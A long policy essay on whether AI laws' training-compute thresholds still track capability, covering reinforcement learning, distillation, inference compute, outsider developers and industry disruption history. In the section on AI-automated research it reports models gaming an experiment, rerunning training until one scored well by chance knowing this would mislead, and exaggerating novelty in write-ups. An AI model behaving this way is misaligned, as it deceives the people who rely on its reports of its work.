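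Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and code. It has therefore probably weakened compute thresholds more for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, where checking an answer may take weeks in a laboratory.

### Compute spent on answers

A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^11 operations to produce one token, or two per parameter. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10^14 operations, and an answer of a million tokens takes about 2 × 10^17, or 1,000 times as many. Training compute is the same in both cases. (In practice the gap is larger, because most models compare each new token with all the earlier ones, which adds to the cost of long answers.)

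If a model performs better when it writes a longer answer, its capability depends partly on compute that a training total doesn't count. C, the smallest amount of training compute that produces a dangerous model, then depends on how much compute people use to run the model. A model that can't plan a cyberattack in 1,000 tokens might manage it in a million. An evaluator who tests only short answers would miss this ability, and a model below the threshold may get no official test at all.

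Inference compute has limits. Developers must train a model to use a long answer well, mostly through reinforcement learning, which the law counts. Long reasoning also can't supply a fact that the model never learned and can't look up. Even so, the shift to inference is the clearest case of compute moving to a place where the law doesn't count it.

The compute a model uses to answer questions is hard to include in the count because even a very long answer uses far less compute than training. Using 10^26 operations would take 500 million answers of a million tokens each.

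### A warning about the end of pretraining

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, a January 2025 working paper, Nicholas Caputo of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued that these changes could undermine nearly every major frontier AI law. He pointed out that regulators had relied on larger pretraining runs to keep progress predictable and confined to a few big companies. He thought the era of pretraining might be ending, partly because developers were running short of good text. One estimate put the world's stock at about 300 trillion tokens, and leading models were using around 15 trillion.

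Those figures leave more room for growth in compute than they seem to, because a developer who used 20 times as much text to train a model 20 times as large would need 400 times the compute. Caputo suspected that developers had already reached the limit, since leading companies had reportedly found their latest large runs disappointing. The finding by Bengio and colleagues a year later suggests that pretraining was still producing gains, although Caputo was right that progress would come increasingly from other methods.

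Caputo uses the term "pretraining frontier" for the most that pretraining alone can achieve. If the leading companies could not get past it, others would catch up, and the leaders' demand for chips would fall, which would make catching up cheaper still. Regulators would then have many more developers to watch, trying different and less predictable methods. But he also describes a scenario in which progress again depends on large amounts of compute, this time for answering questions, generating training data or automating research. Counting compute would still be useful then, but regulators would have to count different kinds.

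His advice covers both possibilities:

- Regulators should follow methods as well as companies, because there are fewer promising methods than developers who might use them.
- If some dangerous abilities turn out to depend on special data, a law could require reports and tests from anyone who trains on it, for example a developer specializing a model for biological research.
- A law could count all compute, including inference. Cloud companies would report customers whose use of a model passed some limit above the compute that had trained it.
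- Governments should hire more technical staff and build cheap automated tests. They could offer free evaluations in return for a safety accreditation that helps a company win customers or lower its insurance costs.

He mostly rejects controls on the ideas themselves, because they could be abused and would not last long. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reproduced the approach behind OpenAI's o1 within a few months.

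The cloud-reporting proposal looks weak given the numbers above. Training a 100-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP. A customer would have to buy 45 million answers of a million tokens each to use that much compute, while someone planning an attack might need only a few hundred. A much lower limit would flag ordinary businesses, and Caputo concedes that dangerous use may not stand out from safe use.

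A data trigger is better targeted, since a model's expert knowledge of weapons probably depends heavily on its training data. But officials would have to define the relevant data well. Hooker's criticism of the biological threshold in President Biden's order shows how easily such a definition can miss a relevant model.

### Synthetic data and distillation

The European Commission's guidelines have the most detailed rules for counting compute. In general, a provider must count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. That includes the compute used to generate synthetic data (training material produced by a model) if the public can't access that data. If the provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100.

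Counting the generated samples that a provider discards can change the total a lot. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. Suppose one model does both, every sample has the same length, and the provider generates 100 samples but trains on only ten. Generation then takes 200 units of compute and training takes 60, for a total of 260. If the provider counted only the ten samples it kept, the total would be 80.

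The rules do, however, let a provider leave out the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because that data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. A provider may also leave out compute used for safety tests, failed experiments, and the training of reward models, which score attempts during reinforcement learning.

When a model is distilled, the provider may also leave out the compute that trained the original model. Technology's Legal Edge reported that the EU adds that compute to the distilled model's total, but the annex to the guidelines excludes it. The EU and the American states are therefore closer on distillation than that report suggests, though they still differ on how to treat the compute used to generate the data.

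Suppose a model with a trillion parameters writes 5 trillion tokens of private training data for a model with 100 billion parameters:

| Computation | FLOP | In the EU's total | In the states' totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the large model | Perhaps 10^26 | No | No |
| Generating the data | 10^25 | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Training the small model | 3 × 10^24 | Yes | Yes |

The small model's total is 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP under the EU's rules, just above the EU threshold. Under the state laws, it is probably 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 3% of their threshold. Much of the small model's ability comes from the large model's training, which neither total includes. If the large model belongs to a rival that keeps the model's size secret, the small model's developer can't accurately calculate the compute used to generate the data.

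With distillation, then, some of the compute behind a small model's abilities is counted in a larger model's total. A developer still has to train the larger model first, and if that takes more compute than the threshold, officials learn of the danger from that developer. They get no notice of the distilled copies, though the clause that New York removed from its RAISE Act would have covered some of them. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, it applied if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. At early-2025 prices, that buys something like 10^24 FLOP, which is far below the threshold for other models.

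The EU's rules close a related gap, because the European Commission counts the compute used to train all the models that a developer merges. It would therefore count the full total for a merged model like Sakana AI's, which is one of the examples Ball uses to argue against thresholds.

### Training spread over many sites

Developers can train one model in several data centres at once. This needs special methods, because the sites must keep exchanging updates to the model's parameters, and distance slows the exchange. Ball notes in his essay for Hyperdimensional that almost everyone in AI research would benefit if these methods worked better. Large companies could combine data centres in places where no single site can get enough electricity, and universities could pool the few chips each has.

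The newsletter issue *ImportAI 449* (March 2026) covered a recent training run that produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. Training a model of this size on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about two-thirds of the EU threshold and 6.5% of the American one.

Spreading a training run across many sites does not change the link between compute and capability. An operation counts the same wherever a chip performs it, and the developer has the same duties. But outsiders find it harder to check the developer's figure, because each data centre's records show only part of the run. Ball describes an extreme case in which millions of people lend the spare capacity of their home computers, but he considers it unlikely. For now, distributed training mainly makes it harder to detect a developer that doesn't report.

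### Models that keep learning after release

A developer that keeps training a model after release adds to the model's compute total. The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its large pretraining run begins as part of the same model's life, even after release. The provider has to monitor the total and notify the Commission if it will cross the threshold. If a model starts at 8 × 10^24 FLOP and its provider adds 2 × 10^23 each month, the model crosses the EU's threshold in its eleventh month. The state laws also count compute from the developer's later modifications.

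The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that, under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, that threshold is 10^25 FLOP. This spares thousands of businesses that make small changes, but if reinforcement learning can produce a large gain with 1% of the original compute, it could also spare companies that make a model much more capable.

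A model can also improve without further training, for example by keeping notes on what worked and reading them next time. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* describes a test by Epoch AI in which models play the same board game ten times. Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over the ten games.

Weapons work is very different from a board game, but the ability to learn from notes could matter there too. When a model learns this way, its parameters and training compute total don't change, and a test before release would miss anything it learned afterwards. As far as anyone has shown, the effect is still small compared with that of reinforcement learning, but it would weaken the link between training compute and capability, and counting training compute more accurately couldn't fix that.

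### Architectures other than the transformer

Most leading language models are transformers, which compare each token with the ones before it. The best-tested alternatives replace most of those comparisons with a running summary of fixed size, so long texts take much less compute to process. These alternatives usually keep some ordinary transformer layers because a summary loses detail.

Kimi Linear, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in October 2025, is a hybrid of this kind. It has 48 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token. Moonshot trained it and a conventional transformer on the same 1.4 trillion tokens, and the hybrid performed better. It could also produce answers up to six times faster when working with a million tokens of text, but its training was only about 1.16 times as efficient. Training each model for the comparison took about 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP,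 roughly one four-thousandth of the American threshold.

Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, from 2026, is a larger hybrid that has 120 billion parameters and uses 12 billion of them for each token. Training it on 25 trillion tokens took about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, still less than a fifth of the EU's threshold.

On this evidence, the new architectures mainly reduce the compute needed to run models and hardly change how much training a capability needs. They could still matter indirectly, because users can run more inference when long answers take less compute.

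However, small-scale results are a poor guide to what happens near the thresholds. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over older networks grew with the size of the training run. A gain of 1.16 times at 10^22 FLOP might be much larger at 10^26 FLOP, or might disappear.

Developers could still count the operations used to train a model with a new architecture. If the usual formula no longer applied, they could calculate the total from their hardware. The laws' definitions of general-purpose models would also still apply, because they depend on training data and range of uses, not architecture. The risk is that the same number of operations would produce a very different level of capability, but nobody has yet shown this at the relevant scale.

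### Can AI invent the next training method?

In the most alarming scenario in the critics' case, from Ball and Ramakrishnan, AI systems discover one efficient method after another. Epoch AI tested part of this scenario in 2026. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment to find out whether a model could invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the model had never seen.

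The human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, or SDPO, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method and 3,000 hours of chip time each, cut off their internet access, and told them to develop a new method that scored better. The models had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results. Epoch AI then compared their improvement over the existing method with SDPO's.

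On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower. At similar training times, the figure fell to 15%. The model also seems to have copied earlier methods. Epoch AI's full report of the same title (Owen, 2026) gives a figure of 2% for Fable 5, and Owen and Bye count Fable 5's technique as a failure.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance, and their records show that they knew this would mislead. Their write-ups exaggerated the novelty of methods that had little effect. A company that relied on such models for research would have to check all their work.

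Newer models did better, but they had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, which would have made the task easier. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original paper's results, and neither did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper to read. These models therefore had trouble both thinking of a good idea and carrying one out.

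Prime Intellect, an AI company, saw something similar when it had models look for better ways to train a small network of 124 million parameters. Some models did much better than others, but none found a fundamentally new method, and the techniques behind the best results all resembled published ones.

AI systems are much better at routine improvement. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that the model that reached 15% in Epoch AI's test carried out the later stages of another OpenAI model's training by itself, from a fairly vague prompt. It also cites Anthropic's view that Claude can handle the incremental work between major changes of method. Import AI reports that scores on PostTrainBench, where AI agents try to improve small models' performance on a chosen test, rose from 9.9% to 23.2% in about six months.

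For thresholds, this suggests that AI is currently more likely to speed up gradual drift than to cause a sudden jump. Agents that tune known methods improve training efficiency gradually, and officials can measure that. This is only moderately reassuring, because Epoch AI's experiment covered one technique on a small budget, while a large company can run thousands of such searches at once and have people pick out the promising results. The finding may also soon be out of date. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported fast progress on the skills that AI research requires.

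SDPO also shows that people are still inventing such methods, and that developing one need not take much compute. If each chip achieved 40% of 10^15 operations per second, 3,000 chip-hours would amount to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a twenty-thousandth of the American threshold. Officials who monitor only large training runs would miss the development of a new method at this scale.

The European Commission lets providers leave research out of their compute count if it improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans". It is unclear whether this exclusion still holds when an AI system learns the lesson and applies it to the next model.

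### Which changes matter most

| Change | Does the legal total include it? | Effect on the link |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | Weakens it while small amounts bring large gains |
| Inference compute | No, except to make training data in the EU | Moves compute to the user |
| Distillation | Only in part | Moves compute to the original model and weakens the link for the copy |
| Training over many sites | Yes | None, but outsiders find the total harder to check |
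| Further training after release | Yes, if the original developer does it | Little |
| Learning from notes | No | Weakens it, so far only slightly |
| New architectures | Yes | Speculative at the scale of the thresholds |
| Methods that AI invents | Yes, once a developer trains with them | Speculative |

Reinforcement learning and distillation currently weaken the link between training compute and capability the most, and developers can combine them. A developer can distil a small model from a large one, improve it with a little reinforcement learning, and let users give it a long time to answer. Each step adds capability while the small model's total training compute stays low. On the evidence so far, this combination is more worrying than any new architecture, and it relies only on methods that already exist.

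Regulators could fix part of this problem within the existing approach by lowering the threshold to allow for reinforcement learning, or by restoring something like New York's distillation clause. But no way of counting training compute can account for the compute a model uses at inference, so evaluators have to test models, including some below the threshold, with as much inference compute as a determined user could afford.

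## Whether an outside developer could get there first

Reinforcement learning and distillation are open to anyone who can afford them, so the next large gain in efficiency could come from a developer that regulators don't already watch. An outside developer would need a good idea, enough compute to test it, and enough compute for the final training run. The experiments usually take a small fraction of the compute used in the final run, so a developer may make a discovery well before it has enough compute to exploit it.

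### What it costs to develop a new method

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tried to measure how much compute the experiments used. He listed 36 pretraining innovations that developers had used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and their predecessors. For each innovation, he estimated the compute used for every model the original paper's researchers had trained, including those trained only for comparison, and added up the results. Where the paper described the hardware, he also worked out the combined speed of the chips.

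The innovation that took the most compute, a way of training a model to predict several tokens at once, used 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1/260 of the American threshold. The transformer took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed could do in about three and a half hours. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no compute. Most of these were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, so researchers could check them without training a whole model.

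Barnett then asked how many of these innovations researchers could still have developed under a cap on compute. His catalogue gives these totals:

| Cap on total operations | Innovations that fit under it, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | 18 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 24 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 29 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 36 |

A cap equal to the compute that trained GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half, as would a hardware cap of eight H100s. MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP for training runs would have ruled out none.

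Barnett therefore concludes that only very tight caps would slow this work much. The compute needed ranges over five orders of magnitude, so doubling or halving a cap affects few innovations. His count also overstates the effect of a cap, because researchers with less compute would run smaller experiments or use the same chips for longer. He expects American export controls on chips to have little effect on such research, since rival countries probably have enough hardware for it already.

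These figures underestimate the compute used for the research. They leave out failed experiments and much of the later work that tested the innovations at scale. They also cover only pretraining and miss whatever OpenAI, Google and Anthropic kept secret. Among innovations that needed a meaningful amount of compute, the amount needed grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continues, the median innovation in this group will need 10^24 FLOP in 2028, which a well-funded start-up could afford but few university groups could.

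Testing at scale may be the bigger obstacle for an outsider. Some methods, like the transformer, help much more in large training runs, so someone with an equally good idea but only a few chips might see a modest gain and never learn how much the idea would help at scale.

### Where earlier breaks came from

In 2012, outsiders got there first. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network in the annual ImageNet competition, in which programs identify objects in photographs. Its error rate was about 15%, compared with about 26% for the next best entry. They had trained it in under a week on two consumer graphics cards, which even at top speed could have performed fewer than 2 × 10^18 operations in that time. They developed the idea, ran the experiments and trained the final network with the resources of a university laboratory.

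Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, using a single machine with eight chips. Many computer science departments could have bought such a machine, so Google's advantage at that stage probably came more from its researchers than from its hardware.

By 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, the final training run took far more compute than any university could supply. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives a speculative estimate of 4 × 10^25 FLOP for o1, more than ten million times what the Toronto group's graphics cards could have done. Three cases are not many, but they suggest that an outsider who wanted to repeat what happened in 2012 would now need a method that made most of that compute unnecessary.

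In his Epoch AI essay, Anson Ho asks whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute could overtake the leaders. These companies could copy the leaders' methods or train on their models' outputs, but both approaches mainly help them catch up. To get ahead, they would have to invent something better.

A company short of compute has more reason to gamble on a method that would save a lot of it, and it loses less if the gamble fails. But the leading companies spend most of their compute on experiments, so they can test more ideas and check whether a method works at scale. They also pay more, with early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earning about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. Ho thinks the richer companies are more likely to find the next big innovation, though he doesn't rule out a breakthrough, like reasoning models, that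 would let a poorer one compete.

Some new companies have the money to try. Sutskever, who created the 2012 network with two colleagues, founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. It had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product, and he has since argued that the field is moving from an age of scaling back to an age of research. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, left to found AMI Labs because he doubts that language models can reach human-level intelligence. His company is working on systems that learn how the physical world behaves. Both companies are well known, but a regulator can't easily find out whether their methods are working.

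### DeepSeek as a test case

DeepSeek is the closest thing to a real test so far. In January 2025 the Chinese company released R1, a reasoning model that came close to o1 on some benchmarks. R1 was open-weight, meaning anyone could download its parameters. Few people outside the field had heard of DeepSeek. Investors were alarmed that it seemed to need so little compute, and Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day.

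Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 40% of the EU's threshold and 4% of the American one. Epoch's guess for o1 is ten times as high.

R1 cost more than many people thought. DeepSeek had reported that it trained V3, the model on which it built R1, with 2,048 Nvidia chips in about two months, at a rental cost of less than $6 million. This figure excluded earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek's parent, a hedge fund called High-Flyer, had bought about 10,000 AI chips several years before. Most press estimates of DeepSeek's staff were between 150 and 200. DeepSeek was small compared with OpenAI, but it had far more resources than a university group.

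DeepSeek followed OpenAI on the main idea. OpenAI had already shown that reinforcement learning could produce a strong reasoning model, and several other companies released their own reasoning models within months. By the measure in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), R1 was 130 days behind the leading closed models when it came out.

DeepSeek did lead in some of the engineering. It developed five of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for V3, though he warns that companies tend to cite their own work. The experiments for those five used about 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP in total, or 13% of Epoch AI's estimate for R1.

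People disagree about how much R1 mattered in practice. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that nobody used it for economically valuable work, which is surely an exaggeration. They think much more highly of two Chinese models from 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.

### How far behind outsiders are now

Open-weight models are a rough guide to how well outside developers are doing, because most of the best ones come from Chinese companies with much less compute than the American leaders. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two of those companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, combined. The comparison is imperfect because Amazon and OpenAI have released open-weight models too.

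On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to Raschka, a closed model had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using a different index, found an average lag of four months in the first part of the year.

Government testers have found larger gaps. DeepSeek's own results for its V4 Pro model suggested that it was about two months behind, but CAISI (2026), whose evaluation included some private tests, put the lag at about eight months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune their models for public tests, deliberately or not, so the longer estimates are probably more accurate.

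Outside developers can still surprise people without taking the lead. The headline of Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) described a reaction to Kimi K3 in July much like the earlier one to R1. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 was well behind the newest leading models at cyberattacks.

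A lag of a few months is less reassuring when one looks at how little compute the followers used. Epoch AI's data include these general-purpose models:

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute | Score on Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 147 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 146 |
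| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 148 |

The scores' margins of error overlap, and the figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative. Even so, half a year after Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 performed about as well with roughly a ninetieth of the compute. Grok 4 used five times the American threshold, while Kimi K2.5 was below the European one.

Part of the reduction in compute may come from distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Ho estimates that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold across a broad range of abilities.

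Distillation also works less well for knowledge than for reasoning. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the small model scored 84% on a mathematics test, compared with R1's 97%, but only 34% on graduate-level science questions, compared with R1's 72%. This fits Hooker's suggestion that small models lose rare, expert material first. If so, a small distilled model would be less useful for biological weapons than for writing code.

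### A capable company with little revenue

Under the three state laws, a start-up that had raised $3 billion but sold nothing would be exempt from most of the duties, even if it trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. If its product then earned $5 billion in one year, it would not count as a large developer until the following January, because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year.

If the start-up reached the same capability with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, it would not be a frontier developer, whatever its revenue. SB 53, in the copy archived by AGORA, encourages but does not require developers to report serious incidents with models below the threshold.

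Z.ai shows that a company can build capable models and be highly valued while earning little revenue. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June, and about as good overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from six months before. Investors valued Z.ai at about $65 billion in July, but its 2025 revenue was only $105 million. If revenue kept doubling every year, as it has since 2022, Z.ai would pass $500 million in 2028 and meet the revenue test from 2029. It would also have to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, which is more than 20 times Epoch AI's estimate for its GLM-4.7 model of December 2025.

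Earlier versions of the state laws would have dealt with such a company better. California's revenue threshold was once $100 million, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists the increase to $500 million among the changes legislators made to answer the bill's opponents. New York's original act used spending instead of revenue. According to the legal publisher JD Supra, it defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on compute for such models. That would cover a rich start-up with nothing to sell. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the 2026 amendment replaced this definition with California's revenue test.

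*More on SB 53*, a newsletter essay from before the bill passed, points out that a model trained with 10^26 operations is no safer because a lean start-up trained it. The essay opposes the whole bill but fairly presents the practical argument for the exemption, which is that compliance is expensive and a law that applied in full to every developer could protect incumbents from new competitors. It also mentions that a large company could get around such tests by paying a small, exempt one to do the regulated work.

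California could fix some of this while keeping the revenue test. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology reviews the definition of a large developer each year and must aim for one that covers "well-resourced" developers. Funds raised or spending on compute would measure a developer's resources better than revenue does.

An entrant can also avoid most of the cost of a final run by improving someone else's open-weight model. It is less clear how the state laws apply here. SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and later modifications together, but it defines a frontier developer by the compute the developer itself has used or intends to use. *More on SB 53* takes this to mean that a company adapting another's model has no duties, though a reader disputes that in a comment below the essay. In New York, companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models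 are exempt, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It is unclear whether that exemption covers a company that retrains such a model with a new method.

### Arriving second, but outside the rules

On this evidence, an outsider is unlikely to be the first to reach a dangerous capability. It is much more likely to reach one within a year of the leading companies, with a model below the thresholds, and the rules would still miss that model. Officials could get a warning from the leader's model, as in the earlier example of a leader and an entrant, but at present it would probably come only months before the outsider's model.

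The best evidence on a dangerous ability concerns cyberattacks. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier. The gap had been six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. In one test, models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a Claude model released less than seven months before it, at roughly half the cost. AISI cautions that this doesn't show whether open models will match the much larger jump that two closed models made in April. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the newer GLM-5.3 was still six to seven months behind.

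AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare. Defenders need that time because a developer can't withdraw an open-weight model after release, and users can remove its safeguards. Users of GLM-5.2 may not need to remove them, since the model never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved writing working attacks on software.

A follower's model can already do real damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3 used security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users to write working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. An attack on a browser falls far short of the billion dollars of damage or 50 casualties in the state laws, but anyone can download the model that wrote it.

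## How leading firms in other industries missed technological breaks

Compute thresholds give officials early warning only if the leading developers usually reach new capabilities first. In other industries, leading companies have sometimes fallen behind after a change in technology that they had the money and skill to master. Researchers have studied these failures since the 1980s and disagree about what causes them and how common they are.

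### When experience becomes a handicap

In 1986, Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson proposed that a major innovation strengthens leading companies and lets in few newcomers when it builds on existing skills, but lets in many when it makes those skills obsolete. They tested this on airlines, cement manufacturers and minicomputer makers. The results supported their main hypotheses, according to AcaWiki's *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*, although the airlines never went through an innovation that destroyed existing skills.

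On this view, reasoning models favoured the leading firms because developers made them by adding reinforcement learning to large pretrained models. A method that didn't need a large pretrained model would be more likely to bring in newcomers.

*Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) found that leading firms can also lose to an innovation that looks minor. Henderson and Clark studied the companies that make photolithographic aligners, the machines that print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. They collected the research costs and sales of every product the industry developed from 1962 to 1986, and interviewed more than 100 people. Four new generations of machine followed the original contact aligner, and a new entrant took the lead each time.

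| New generation | Company that took the lead | Its share of that generation's sales to 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity aligner | Canon | 67% |
| Scanning projection aligner | Perkin-Elmer | 78% |
| First stepper | GCA | 55% |
| Second stepper | Nikon | 70% |

Each of these machines needed little new science and used familiar parts, but changed how the parts had to work together. Henderson and Clark call this an architectural innovation, meaning the architecture of a product, not of a neural network. A company organizes its departments and habits around the product it already makes, and its engineers learn which details they can safely ignore, which saves time until a new design makes those details important.

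Kasper Instruments had about half the market for contact aligners, which press a patterned mask against the wafer. A proximity aligner holds the mask slightly above the wafer, so the mechanism that sets the gap must be much more precise. Kasper treated its own proximity aligner as a small modification of its existing machine. When customers complained about accuracy, Kasper blamed errors elsewhere in their production process, which it believed had caused most of the problems with its older aligners. A Kasper team then examined Canon's machine and dismissed it as a copy of their own. They hadn't noticed the redesigned gap mechanism because they didn't think that part mattered.

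Kasper left the industry in 1981. It had other troubles, including several changes of top management, but GCA later made the same mistake about Nikon's stepper. In nearly every case, the leaders invested heavily in the next generation but had little success with it.

Perkin-Elmer's mistake is probably the most relevant to AI. Its engineers correctly forecast how each component of the rival stepper would improve, but not how much the improvements would add to one another. Someone who tracked distillation, reinforcement learning and inference compute separately could make the same mistake about a small model that combines all three.

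### When good customers want something else

Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School explained such failures differently in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997). He concentrated on hard disk drives because the industry changed so quickly that he could observe several generations of products in a short time. As the disks shrank from 14 inches across to 2.5, many leading manufacturers fell behind.

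Christensen's earlier history of the industry, *Rigid Disk Drive Industry* (1993), describes how the leaders worked hard on the components that their best customers needed but neglected new markets, where newcomers were selling drives with a different design. Those drives improved quickly, and the newcomers eventually took over the older markets as well. So Christensen thought the leaders could have built the new product but paid too much attention to their existing customers, whereas Kasper had tried to build the new product and failed.

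### What the critics found

In *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015), Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested Christensen's theory on 77 cases from two of his books. They questioned at least one expert on each case, without mentioning the theory until the end. They asked whether the established companies had been improving their products, whether the products had become better than customers needed, whether the companies could have responded to the newcomer, and whether they then lost significant market share. When experts on the same case disagreed, King and Baatartogtokh resolved the disagreement in the theory's favor.

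All four conditions held in only seven cases, or 9%. In 78% of cases, the established companies had not gone beyond what customers needed. In 39%, they could not have responded. National postal services, for example, could not have beaten AOL at email. Established companies lost out in 62% of cases, which is still a lot, but Christensen had picked these cases as examples of disruption.

The theory has also failed as a forecast. In 1995, Christensen and Joseph Bower warned that companies sticking with 2.5-inch drives would lose to makers of 1.8-inch drives. Manufacturers later stopped making 1.8-inch drives.

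King and Baatartogtokh suggest several simpler explanations, one of which they compare to a gold rush. In at least 30% of the cases, a new opportunity such as the internet attracted many companies at once. Established companies chose as well as anyone, but newcomers greatly outnumbered them. If five established companies and 95 newcomers all have the same chance of finding the best approach, a newcomer will find it 95% of the time.

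This explanation should worry AI regulators more than Christensen's does, because it applies even if the leaders make no mistakes. Suppose 100 small developers each have a 1% chance of discovering a much more efficient training method in a given year. If their chances are independent, there is about a 63% chance that at least one succeeds that year. Nobody knows the real numbers, but Barnett's catalogue of pretraining innovations suggests that many groups have the resources to try.

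The historian Jill Lepore attacked Christensen's evidence more broadly in the New Yorker. Her main charge in *The Disruption Machine* (2014) was that he had handpicked his cases and that they don't support his argument, according to Electronic Design's *Lepore challenges 'The Innovator's Dilemma,' Christensen responds*. One of her examples was Seagate, which Christensen had presented as a victim of smaller drives. Slate (2014) points out that it was still a leading company. Seagate also survived the mergers that reduced the number of global drive makers from a dozen to three in 20 years (Igami and Uetake, 2016, *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*).

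An expert whom King and Baatartogtokh interviewed said that Seagate overlooked 3.5-inch drives and temporarily lost its lead, but usually responded well to new technology. Christensen had answered earlier critics by saying that statistical tests were too blunt and that detailed case histories would support him. King and Baatartogtokh examined the case histories and found that most of them didn't fit his theory.

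### Knowing about a change and still delaying

The economist Mitsuru Igami used statistics to find out why established disk-drive makers were slow to adopt new drive sizes, and his results support part of Christensen's account. His 2013 working paper covers 178 companies over 23 years. Only about half of the established companies moved to a new size of drive, and those that did were about two years behind the newcomers.

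Igami built a model of competition in the industry that included three influences on when a company would switch:

- An established company's new drives would take sales from its old ones.
- By moving early, it could discourage rivals from entering.
- Its costs of developing the new drive might be higher or lower than a newcomer's.

Igami then simulated what companies would have done if they had ignored each influence. In the published version of *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (2017), he found that lost sales of old drives explained at least 57% of the gap between established companies and newcomers. Established companies were slower even though they could develop the new drives more cheaply.

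Suppose a new product would earn $100 million and wipe out an old one that earns $60 million. A newcomer would gain the full $100 million, but the established company would gain only $40 million, so it has less reason to hurry. It can fall behind even if it understands the technology. Igami notes that drive makers widely shared the same technology roadmap, so an official who visited the leading companies could have learned about the smaller drives well before those companies sold any.

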